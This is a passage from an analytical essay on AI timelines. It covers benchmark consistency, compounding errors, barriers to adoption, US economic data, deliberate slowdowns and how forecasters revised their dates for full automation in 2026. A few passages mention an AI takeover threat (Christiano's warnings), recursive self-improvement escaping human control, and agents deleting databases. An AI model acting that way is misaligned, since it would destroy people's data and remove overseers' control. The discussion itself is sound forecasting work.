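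*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests models on questions that are easy for people. Its 544 questions are based on 136 originals, each of which at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question. The two scores would have been nearly equal if each model had failed every version of the same few questions. Evidently, a model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong on another try or in a slightly different version.

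People make simple errors too. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They then dropped the questions that fewer than three of the four had solved, which favours people. On the 136 questions left, 90.8% of the answers were correct, below the best models' single-try scores. All four people were right on only 86 of the questions (63%), but comparing that with the models' 86% isn't fair, because four different people answered once each, while each model had to be consistent with itself.

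About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from visual mistakes, such as misreading a picture. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Such mistakes could matter in office work that relies on images, such as accounting from scanned invoices and photographs of damaged goods.

Small error rates matter because jobs have many steps. Suppose closing the month's books takes twenty steps, and an AI gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a correct close is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the books would be wrong about four months a year.

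This calculation is too pessimistic if the AI can find and repair its own mistakes. If p is the chance of getting a step right and r is the share of mistakes that the AI repairs in time, its chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error is:

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

| Mistakes the AI repairs | 20 steps at 98% each | 100 steps at 98% each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| Half | 82% | 37% |
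| Nine in ten | 96% | 82% |

An AI can repair more mistakes when they are easy to notice and can be undone. A program that crashes or a ledger that doesn't balance is a clear sign of a mistake. A payment to a fraudster shows no sign of error until the real supplier complains, and by then the money may be gone. Astra's blank answers (22%) were an intermediate case because there was a warning, but Astra misunderstood it.

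The 67% figure would also be too low if errors clustered in a few kinds of input. An AI that fails only on handwritten receipts will close the books perfectly in any month that has none, and the accountant can learn to handle those receipts herself.

### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-6 Astra's results vary widely by task. In tests by Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen, which Mantell and Stewart summarise, it won 98% of its runs of the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at the basic difficulty. It met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for office tasks and matched the freelancer on about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. These percentages measure different things, but only the game has fixed rules, an obvious goal and nothing to find out from colleagues. Clear rules alone aren't enough, though. At the game's hardest difficulty, Astra wins 17% of its runs, while the best human players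 win an estimated 85%.

In these tests, models do best when someone has specified the task and supplied the context, and when mistakes soon become visible. They do worse when they have to judge what is important, and their small inconsistencies add up over a long job. An employer can help with specification and context. If the wholesaler gave an AI the accountant's mailbox, ten years of ledgers and a written procedure for the monthly close, the AI's work would probably improve at once, without a better model.

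The procedure would be harder to write for the rest of her job. She may not be able to explain how she decides which of nine open problems can wait, and foreseeing every case well enough to write it down would already be much of the work. For those decisions, the employer needs a model with good judgment of its own. The employer can partly improve consistency by using software to check totals and a second AI to review the first one's work, but neither helps much if both models misread the same invoice.

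## From capable software to acting in the world

An employer could give an AI the accountant's mailbox and ledgers within a week. Other changes would take longer, and some depend on banks, tax offices and parliaments, so people might keep doing most cognitive work for years after AI becomes able to do it.

### What a capable AI would still lack

Much of what the accountant knows is tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. An AI can learn it on the job, but that takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss whether the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Narayanan had argued that an AI travel agent has to encounter failures in real use before it can learn from them. Developers must wait for those failures, and customers may not want to suffer them.

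The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, suggests paying enough people to let you record them at a task, then training the next model on the recordings, as a shortcut. A company that recorded a thousand accountants would see a thousand year-ends in one year, though it would still need five months to record a dispute that runs from November to March. Learning this way could plausibly delay automation by a year or two, but it's hard to see how it would take decades.

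The next obstacle is access. Personal agents in 2026 can already send email and buy things, and a user can give them permission in minutes. Companies can't hand over authority as easily. The furniture wholesaler may require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it, so that neither can steal alone. If copies of the same AI do both jobs, this check offers much less protection, and the company needs a new one before it can safely let the AI make payments.

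Somebody also has to be held responsible for mistakes. After a wrong tax return, the authorities can fine the wholesaler and the accountant can lose her licence. An AI has no licence or savings to lose, so the employer, the AI company or an insurer must carry the risk. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) count liability law and industry-specific regulation among the barriers that already slow AI's effects. Programming has few such barriers, which is one reason AI's effect on programming may be a poor guide to its effect on medicine or auditing.

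Firms also have to reorganise. Electricity took decades to raise factory productivity, and Rinehart (2026), in testimony for the US Senate's banking committee, explained why. Manufacturers had laid out their factories around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Electric power made a different layout possible, but owners had to redesign their factories to use it. The wholesaler's monthly close is a little like the old layout. It exists partly because people need days to gather the figures. An AI could update the books every hour, but the company gains little from that until its managers, lender and auditor stop working to a monthly timetable.

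Some questions can't be answered on a computer. Suppose the wholesaler wants to know whether a new glue will hold sofa frames together in a damp warehouse. Choosing the glue and designing the test are cognitive work, but the test still takes a winter. If a project takes six months of thinking and six of waiting, instant thinking only doubles its speed. An AI with better judgment could speed it up further by getting the answer from one test where people would have needed three.

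Physical work comes last. At first an AI could direct people by phone, but replacing them would require robots and the factories to build them. For example, if the world had a million capable robots and needed a billion, the number would have to double about ten times. That would take ten years if it doubled annually, or two and a half if it doubled every three months. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post from May 2026, predicts much better robots in the coming years but argues that removing people from the physical economy will still take time.

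### The last tenth of a job

Simple arithmetic shows how much the remaining human work matters. If AI does a share s of a job k times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old pace, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a job takes people 100 hours. AI does 90 hours' worth of it ten times as fast, in 9 hours, and people spend 10 hours on the rest. The job then takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI were instant, the job would still take 10 hours, so the speedup could not exceed 10 times.

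| Share of the job that AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Instant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |
| 100% | 10× | 100× | No limit from the job itself |

Automating the last tenth of the job makes it less than twice as fast, cutting the total from 19 hours to 10 (the first column), but it also eliminates the 10 hours of human work. Until the AI can do that last tenth, the company needs one accountant for every ten jobs' worth of work, however good the AI is at the rest. Afterwards, the company can do as many jobs as it has computing power for, and it can run a thousand copies of the AI in the last week of December and three in January. An AI that does all of a job could therefore change the economy far more than one that does 95% of it.

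Software gives a rough check on the formula. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. The formula gives the same 30% gain if coding had taken up 26% of the work and AI made it eight times as fast. Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so 26% is plausible. Making coding instant would then raise the gain only from 30% to 36%. Lines of code are a poor measure of speed, and releases may have become bigger, so the agreement isn't strong evidence for the formula.

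### What shows up in the economy

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* uses a nationally representative survey to estimate how much Americans use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Nordqvist (2026) reported the tracker's May figures in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | 40.5% |
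| Share of all work hours spent using it | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The share of workers in August was about the same as the 40.7% recorded in November 2025. Time savings have grown slowly, from 1.6% of hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. In August, workers spent 5.3% of their hours using AI and would have needed another 2.1% of their hours to do the same work without it, so by their own account AI made that work about 1.4 times as fast.

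Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly, while the 9% who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of the hours saved. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that AI use has reached most occupations, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. The model's abilities can't explain why one accountant uses AI for a task and another with much the same job doesn't.

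Headline figures for AI adoption can be much higher, because surveys count different things. At the end of 2025, according to TechInformed, about 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

Experts on the LEAP panel expected use to grow quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours by 2030. Experts typically saw a 75% chance of at least 9%, and the public's median forecast was 10%. The report's estimate for November 2024 was 4.1%, though panelists had seen an earlier figure of 2%. If use kept growing exponentially at the average rate between that 4.1% and the May 2026 figure, it would reach about 23% at the end of 2030, which is above the experts' median forecast. Using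 the August figure, from three months later, gives about 10%, which is below it.

Even an accurate forecast of this number would reveal little about full cognitive automation, because an assisted hour is still an hour that a person works. If AI took over the accountant's job entirely, her hours would disappear from the statistic, so fully automating some jobs could leave the share unchanged or even lower it.

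AI's effect on total output has been modest too, and so far it comes mostly from the extra demand created by data centres and rising share prices. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the recent surge in data-centre investment. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He calls this "just one model". His estimate excludes any gains from people using AI at work, and he describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large".

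Furman had estimated in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Most firms had not yet used it on a large scale. Some had become temporarily less productive because they had hired people to work out how to use it, and perhaps a tenth had made large gains. He expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

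Effects on jobs are also hard to find. Carollo, Crane and colleagues judged them small and mixed in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, though they found some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers. They also found that most of the recent rise in US productivity growth began before generative AI spread. Narayanan and Kapoor report that employment of software engineers is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than Federal Reserve economists estimate it would without AI.

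Layoff announcements can overstate or understate AI's effect on employment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff, and by late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had done so. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research showing that AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring, which the form would not record.

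All these figures describe AI that people still have to supervise. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end. In that case the formula predicts small effects, which is what economists have found. These findings are weak evidence about what would happen once AI could also do the supervising.

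### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think change would be gradual even then. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that a new capability has to pass through products, organisations, laws and habits before it changes society, and that people can control the pace at each stage.

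Their June 2026 essay applies this to software engineering, which they describe as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer, but somebody who understands the business still has to do the first and last. In one dataset of volunteers' sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the agents' code remained in the version the developers finally saved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the engineer to become something like a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting. They argue that people move on to harder decisions as AI takes over simpler ones.

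In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) restated the argument but said the framework is right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. Less than a year earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had claimed that the thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan now says people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

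In a September note, Narayanan conceded more. His team had found that AI agents lack creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but he set this aside because those weaknesses might soon go away. He argued instead that once people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, which leaves them the work between tasks that is hard to specify but still essential. So he expects a human bottleneck to remain even if AI does every specified task in a job. He also thinks this bottleneck is desirable because it keeps people in control, but he acknowledges that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break that control.

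The accountant is doing the work between tasks when she notices that invoices are missing and decides whom to chase. This is cognitive work, so an AI that couldn't do it would not meet the definition of full cognitive automation. If Narayanan means that AI will never learn to do it, he is forecasting that AI won't reach the milestone. If he means that people should keep this work for themselves, he could be right however capable AI becomes, but then the bottleneck lasts only as long as people choose to maintain it.

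### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

theahura thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI can learn everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it can, theahura considers it almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. That goes too far, since the law can require a human signature whether or not the human adds anything. But theahura is right that people can't keep moving to harder decisions if AI is already better at those too.

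An AI capable of all cognitive work could also help to remove the obstacles to its own use, because much of the work of adopting a technology is cognitive:

| Obstacle | What such an AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Interview staff and practise in many firms at once | Cases that unfold over months |
| Access and authority | Design new controls and document every action | Winning the trust of banks and managers |
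| Legal responsibility | Draft contracts and assemble safety evidence | Courts and legislatures |
| Reorganisation | Plan the new process, or run a new firm built around it | Existing contracts and equipment |
| Physical experiments | Choose better tests and simulate some of them | The remaining tests |
| Robots | Design the robots and their factories | Mining, construction and power supply |

The same formula applies to adoption. Nobody has measured how the time divides between work AI can speed up and work it can't, but suppose adoption would take 20 years at the human pace, with 15 spent on planning, design and negotiation and five on physical work and legal procedure. If AI does the planning, design and negotiation ten times as fast, adoption takes six and a half years. That is much faster than the adoption of electricity, but it would still put widespread automation in the second half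 of the 2030s if the capability arrived in 2030. If physical work and legal procedure took 15 of the 20 years instead, adoption would take 15 and a half years.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarizes the views of people who expect a rapid transformation. Some of them believe superintelligence would compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Robots are central to such forecasts because they can help build more robots, which would shorten each doubling. theahura points out that a lot of capital is already going into robotics.

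Competition might also weaken the obstacles. If a wholesaler without an accountant can charge less for sofas, its rivals will want to do without one too. Some commentators conclude that paying people to stay in control will become too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that law and professional norms can keep people accountable, and that stories of badly supervised agents deleting databases spread widely because such carelessness is unusual. Both forces will probably matter, but their relative strength will vary by field. Little regulation slows the automation of graphic design for small businesses, while a hospital can't decide to do without licensed doctors.

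### Slowing AI on purpose

Delay can also be deliberate. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that if an effective slowdown were possible, it "would likely be a good thing", as the newsletter *6/4* reported. Narayanan's September note quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. In November, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further, warning that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and calling for a pause until security and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) are much better.

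In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) wrote that the question of whether to "pace the frontier" was by then central to almost every discussion of AI safety he came across, but he doubted that this was the right debate to have.

The measures that companies and politicians took or proposed in 2026 would affect the date in different ways. When one company pauses its own training, it falls behind by roughly the length of the pause, but the date at which anyone reaches the milestone may not move if a rival carries on. A limit on capabilities that all the leading companies observed would have a larger effect. They could improve their models up to the limit, but would then have to show that going further was safe. If the limit lay below full cognitive automation, the date would depend on how long it took to show this, which can't be predicted from trends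 in chips or time horizons.

A bill has no effect until it becomes law, and then its effect depends on what it forbids and where a government can enforce it. Narayanan would rather regulate the closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, than limit computing power. Under such a rule, companies could keep improving their models with human researchers in charge, but they would lose the feedback that the forecasts with the earliest dates depend on.

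Many forecasts assume that none of this happens, and dropping that assumption can change them a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2030 if nobody slows AI down, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that date out. If the slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or not, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. But governments and companies are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fast. If a slowdown happened only in cases where AI would otherwise have reached the milestone by 2030, the overall chance would be 60% − 25%, or 35%.

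## How forecasters have moved their dates

Most people who publish dates for full cognitive automation have changed them several times since 2023. In the spring of 2026, FutureSearch charted these changes for thirteen people, for the forecasting platform Metaculus and for its own forecast. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the dates moved earlier. During 2025, many moved later, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only Todd's moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

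The chart applies FutureSearch's loose definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour, to every forecast, though not everyone was forecasting exactly that. It is therefore more useful for seeing which way each person moved than for comparing dates between people. It also includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts. Someone whose view hasn't changed has less reason to publish a second one, so the chart may overstate how much forecasters agreed in early 2026.

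### Kokotajlo and Lifland before 2025

The fullest record covers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, going back to 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland. By AGI they now mean TED-AI, though some of the early entries were converted from forecasts of other events.

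In 2018, Kokotajlo's median was around 2070, judging from the 30% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. It moved to about 2050 in early 2020 and to 2029 in 2021. By the end of 2022, when he was working at OpenAI, it was 2027.

In 2021, Lifland forecast transformative AI for 2060. He assumed at the time that people interested in AI safety were biased toward early dates. In July 2022 he changed his forecast to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. By January 2024 his forecast was 2038, and by mid-2024 it was 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why he made the last change, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

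The two also influenced each other. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. *AI 2027* was nearly finished by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The rest of the team had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the team thought there was about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly.

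### The later dates of 2025

| Forecaster and milestone | Median in April 2025 | In January 2026 | In April 2026 | In August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AC | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland, AC | – | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – |
| Lifland, TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – |

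Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's TED-AI median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Lifland moved to 2033 in July, after correcting mistakes in the *AI 2027* model and seeing METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down. In November he moved to 2035 because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and to 2030 in November, because events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

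Kokotajlo then pushed his date to December 2030 because of the new model, although it clashed with his intuitions. He wrote in AI Futures Project's December post that those intuitions were probably wrong and that he was mostly relying on the model. He still gave some weight to his sense that automated coding could not be more than five years away, given how much had happened in the previous five.

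Many news outlets reported a much bigger change. TechCentral.ie, for example, wrote that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, which pushed superintelligence to 2034. AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared two different kinds of date. The year 2027 had been the single most likely year, while the new dates came from running the model once with every uncertain number set to its median. Several newspapers had also presented the default result on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's numbers. The 2034 date appears to be that default result. It was not anyone's considered forecast, and it concerned superintelligence, which comes after TED-AI.

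### Two earlier moves in 2026

Three months later, both forecasters reversed much of the change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their TED-AI medians also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

They gave several reasons. METR's newer set of tasks showed faster growth in time horizons, and the latest models had kept up the pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. They also cited the annualised revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

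A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Suppose the horizon grows at a steady rate and his old date was November 2029, 46 months after January 2026. At 5.5 months per doubling, that is about 8.4 doublings:

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Months from January 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old doubling time, three-year horizon | 8.4 | 46 | November 2029 |
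| New doubling time, three-year horizon | 8.4 | 33 | October 2028 |
| New doubling time, one-year horizon | 6.8 | 27 | April 2028 |

The full model is more complicated, but this comes close to his new date of mid-2028. About two thirds of the move comes from the doubling time, which METR's data can at least partly support. The rest comes from a changed opinion about what an AC requires, which no measurement could have settled.

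In August, AI Futures Project said its forecasts had "got slightly shorter". Kokotajlo became more confident because the model's three methods agreed. He also compared events with *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they thought it was nearer 75%, which would bring an AC in mid-2027 if it continued.

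Kokotajlo's forecast changed more than the description implies. In April he expected to wait about 27 months for an AC, and four and a half months later, in August, he expected to wait about 15. The group had also settled that its dates, from August onward, would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Anyone who had been making that allowance would get an earlier date just by dropping it.

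### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues announced that every forecaster in the group now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in the group, and he gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also now gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Seven months earlier, Lifland's median for TED-AI had been about mid-2033.

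Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8, treating 80% as a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale). This speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even with Kokotajlo's numbers, their August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

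They then estimated the SAR's arrival in six ways:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
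| Uplift per benchmark point | Each point on Epoch AI's index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | AI can keep speeding up its own progress through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate count | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Uplift per benchmark point gives December if Anthropic's staff are right about how much AI has helped them, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until the past year. The first four methods ignore any extra speed from automating more of the research, so their dates could be too late. The labour estimate could also be too early, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps.

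For the filtered model, the forecasters ran their August model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7 in November 2026. In a typical remaining simulation, AI matched Anthropic's median researcher in research taste by September. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates came out later, because a speed-up that was already noticeable in May must have grown more slowly since then.

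Filtering assumes that the model was sound and that events followed one of its rarer paths. But when a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and the outcome seems to happen, that is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in both its numbers and its structure. One of the main possible mistakes they identified was how the model treats coding AI that is close to an AC. They called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion, so they had adopted a much earlier date before they knew why the previous one was wrong.

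METR's estimate might also be too high. At 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of about 1.2, which would leave much less for the model to explain. Most of the six dates would also be later, because they rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic and its staff. The methods agree partly because they use evidence about the same company.

### How others reacted

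Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, but he now expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI. His evidence included METR's report and AI's quick progress in fields such as mathematics, where answers can be checked. He concluded that AI would advance quickly in AI research too.

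Patel is no more impressed than before by what current models can do in an office. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He still thinks the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong". His new date depends on automated researchers giving models the learning abilities they lack.

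Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a probability instead of a median. According to Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he saw a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slowed down. If the chance stayed at one in three every year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% after about 1.7 years, in the summer of 2028. Christiano did not say the yearly chance would stay constant, so this date is only for comparing his number with the medians.

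Other forecasters had changed their dates before METR's report came out. In the spring, Greenblatt gave early 2031 as his median for full automation of AI research, about two years earlier than the median he gave after GPT-5's release in August 2025. He has since decided that the date should be slightly later, mostly because he thought about it more carefully, and said his views weren't very stable. In October, Demis Hassabis revised his forecast to between late 2028 and late 2029, a change of only about a year, and his previous forecast had already allowed a year either way. Shane Legg has hardly changed the 2028 date he gave in 2001.

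Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo disagreed less than these dates suggest. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought the world needed a serious plan either way. They differ mainly over whether AI can produce a decade's progress in a few months from a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak, so he gives it a one-in-five chance and otherwise expects a wait of many years.

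Some readers of METR's report thought people were updating too far. Mowshowitz gave an SAR in 2027 somewhat less than a 50% chance and worried that others were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought many were making an update they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then grew uncomfortable with his position. His most important objection is that the findings concern only AI research. If AI needs data from other kinds of work, there could be a long delay between an SAR and TED-AI, and METR's findings don't indicate how long.

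Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers as much as they report. He calculates that if AI made each of them seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest models. He converts this to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the latest models with the older GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so his figure excludes the speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself, and the total could be well above 1.3 and still far below seven.

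Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose new models have caught up on public benchmarks. Its reported results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. If AI's help with research now decided which company leads, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, because it appears to get less of that help. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models.

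These are the main forecasts, with the event that each one is about:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Since 2001 | Human-level AI | Median of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Median of about early 2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | In two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | SAR | More likely than not in 2027 |
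| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Tadepalli | 22 November 2026 | TED-AI | Unlikely in 2027 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

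### Shared evidence and social influence

Most of the forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 were reacting to the same METR report, and some were reacting to each other, so their changes are not fully independent evidence. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write much of the essay that announced his new date. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was already shortening his timelines, wrote that Patel's interview with Christiano added "further fuel" to that process. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) gave Christiano's words considerable weight because of Christiano's standing in the field.

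It can be reasonable to learn from a well-informed person in this way, but there is a risk of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster gives an SAR in 2027 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She reads the METR report and judges that its findings are three times as likely if an SAR is that close as if it isn't. Her odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. Then three colleagues announce earlier dates. If she treats each announcement as new evidence of the same strength, her odds rise to 81 to 4, or 95%. But if her colleagues chose earlier dates only because they had read the same report, she should have stayed at 43%.

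People who work on AI may also influence one another's forecasts, because they share offices, friends and a city. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argued in September that the leading companies and the competitive AI scene in San Francisco amplify any concern about AI. He recalled that the main dangers people debated in 2023 and 2024 had not arrived on the predicted schedule. Still, employees of these companies use the strongest models before anyone else, so an outsider can't dismiss their dates as mere groupthink. Williams describes how people in AI safety have come to share the same expectations, but also points out that some of them have impressive forecasting records.

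### When the next move is predictable

FutureSearch raises another problem, which would affect even a forecaster who worked alone. Its post ends with its author half-admitting to knowing which way the next revision will go. A forecaster who knows that should already have moved, because today's probability ought to equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster expects to hold later:

P(now) = average of P(later)

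Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 40% chance by the end of 2030. She thinks there is a 75% chance that next month's evidence will raise her estimate to 60%, and a 25% chance that it will lower it to 30%. The weighted average is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%, or 52.5%, so she should raise her estimate to 52.5% today.

The rule applies to probabilities and not to median dates, which can drift predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake. If a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in each year, the median is always about 3.1 years away, so every year that passes without the milestone moves the median a year later. The forecaster therefore knows in advance that she has an 80% chance of announcing a delay after a year. The rule still holds for her probability that the milestone arrives within a fixed period. For the next four years, that probability is 59%. After one year, it rises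 to 100% if the milestone has arrived, or falls to 49% for the remaining three years if it hasn't. Weighted by their chances of 20% and 80%, these outcomes average 59%.

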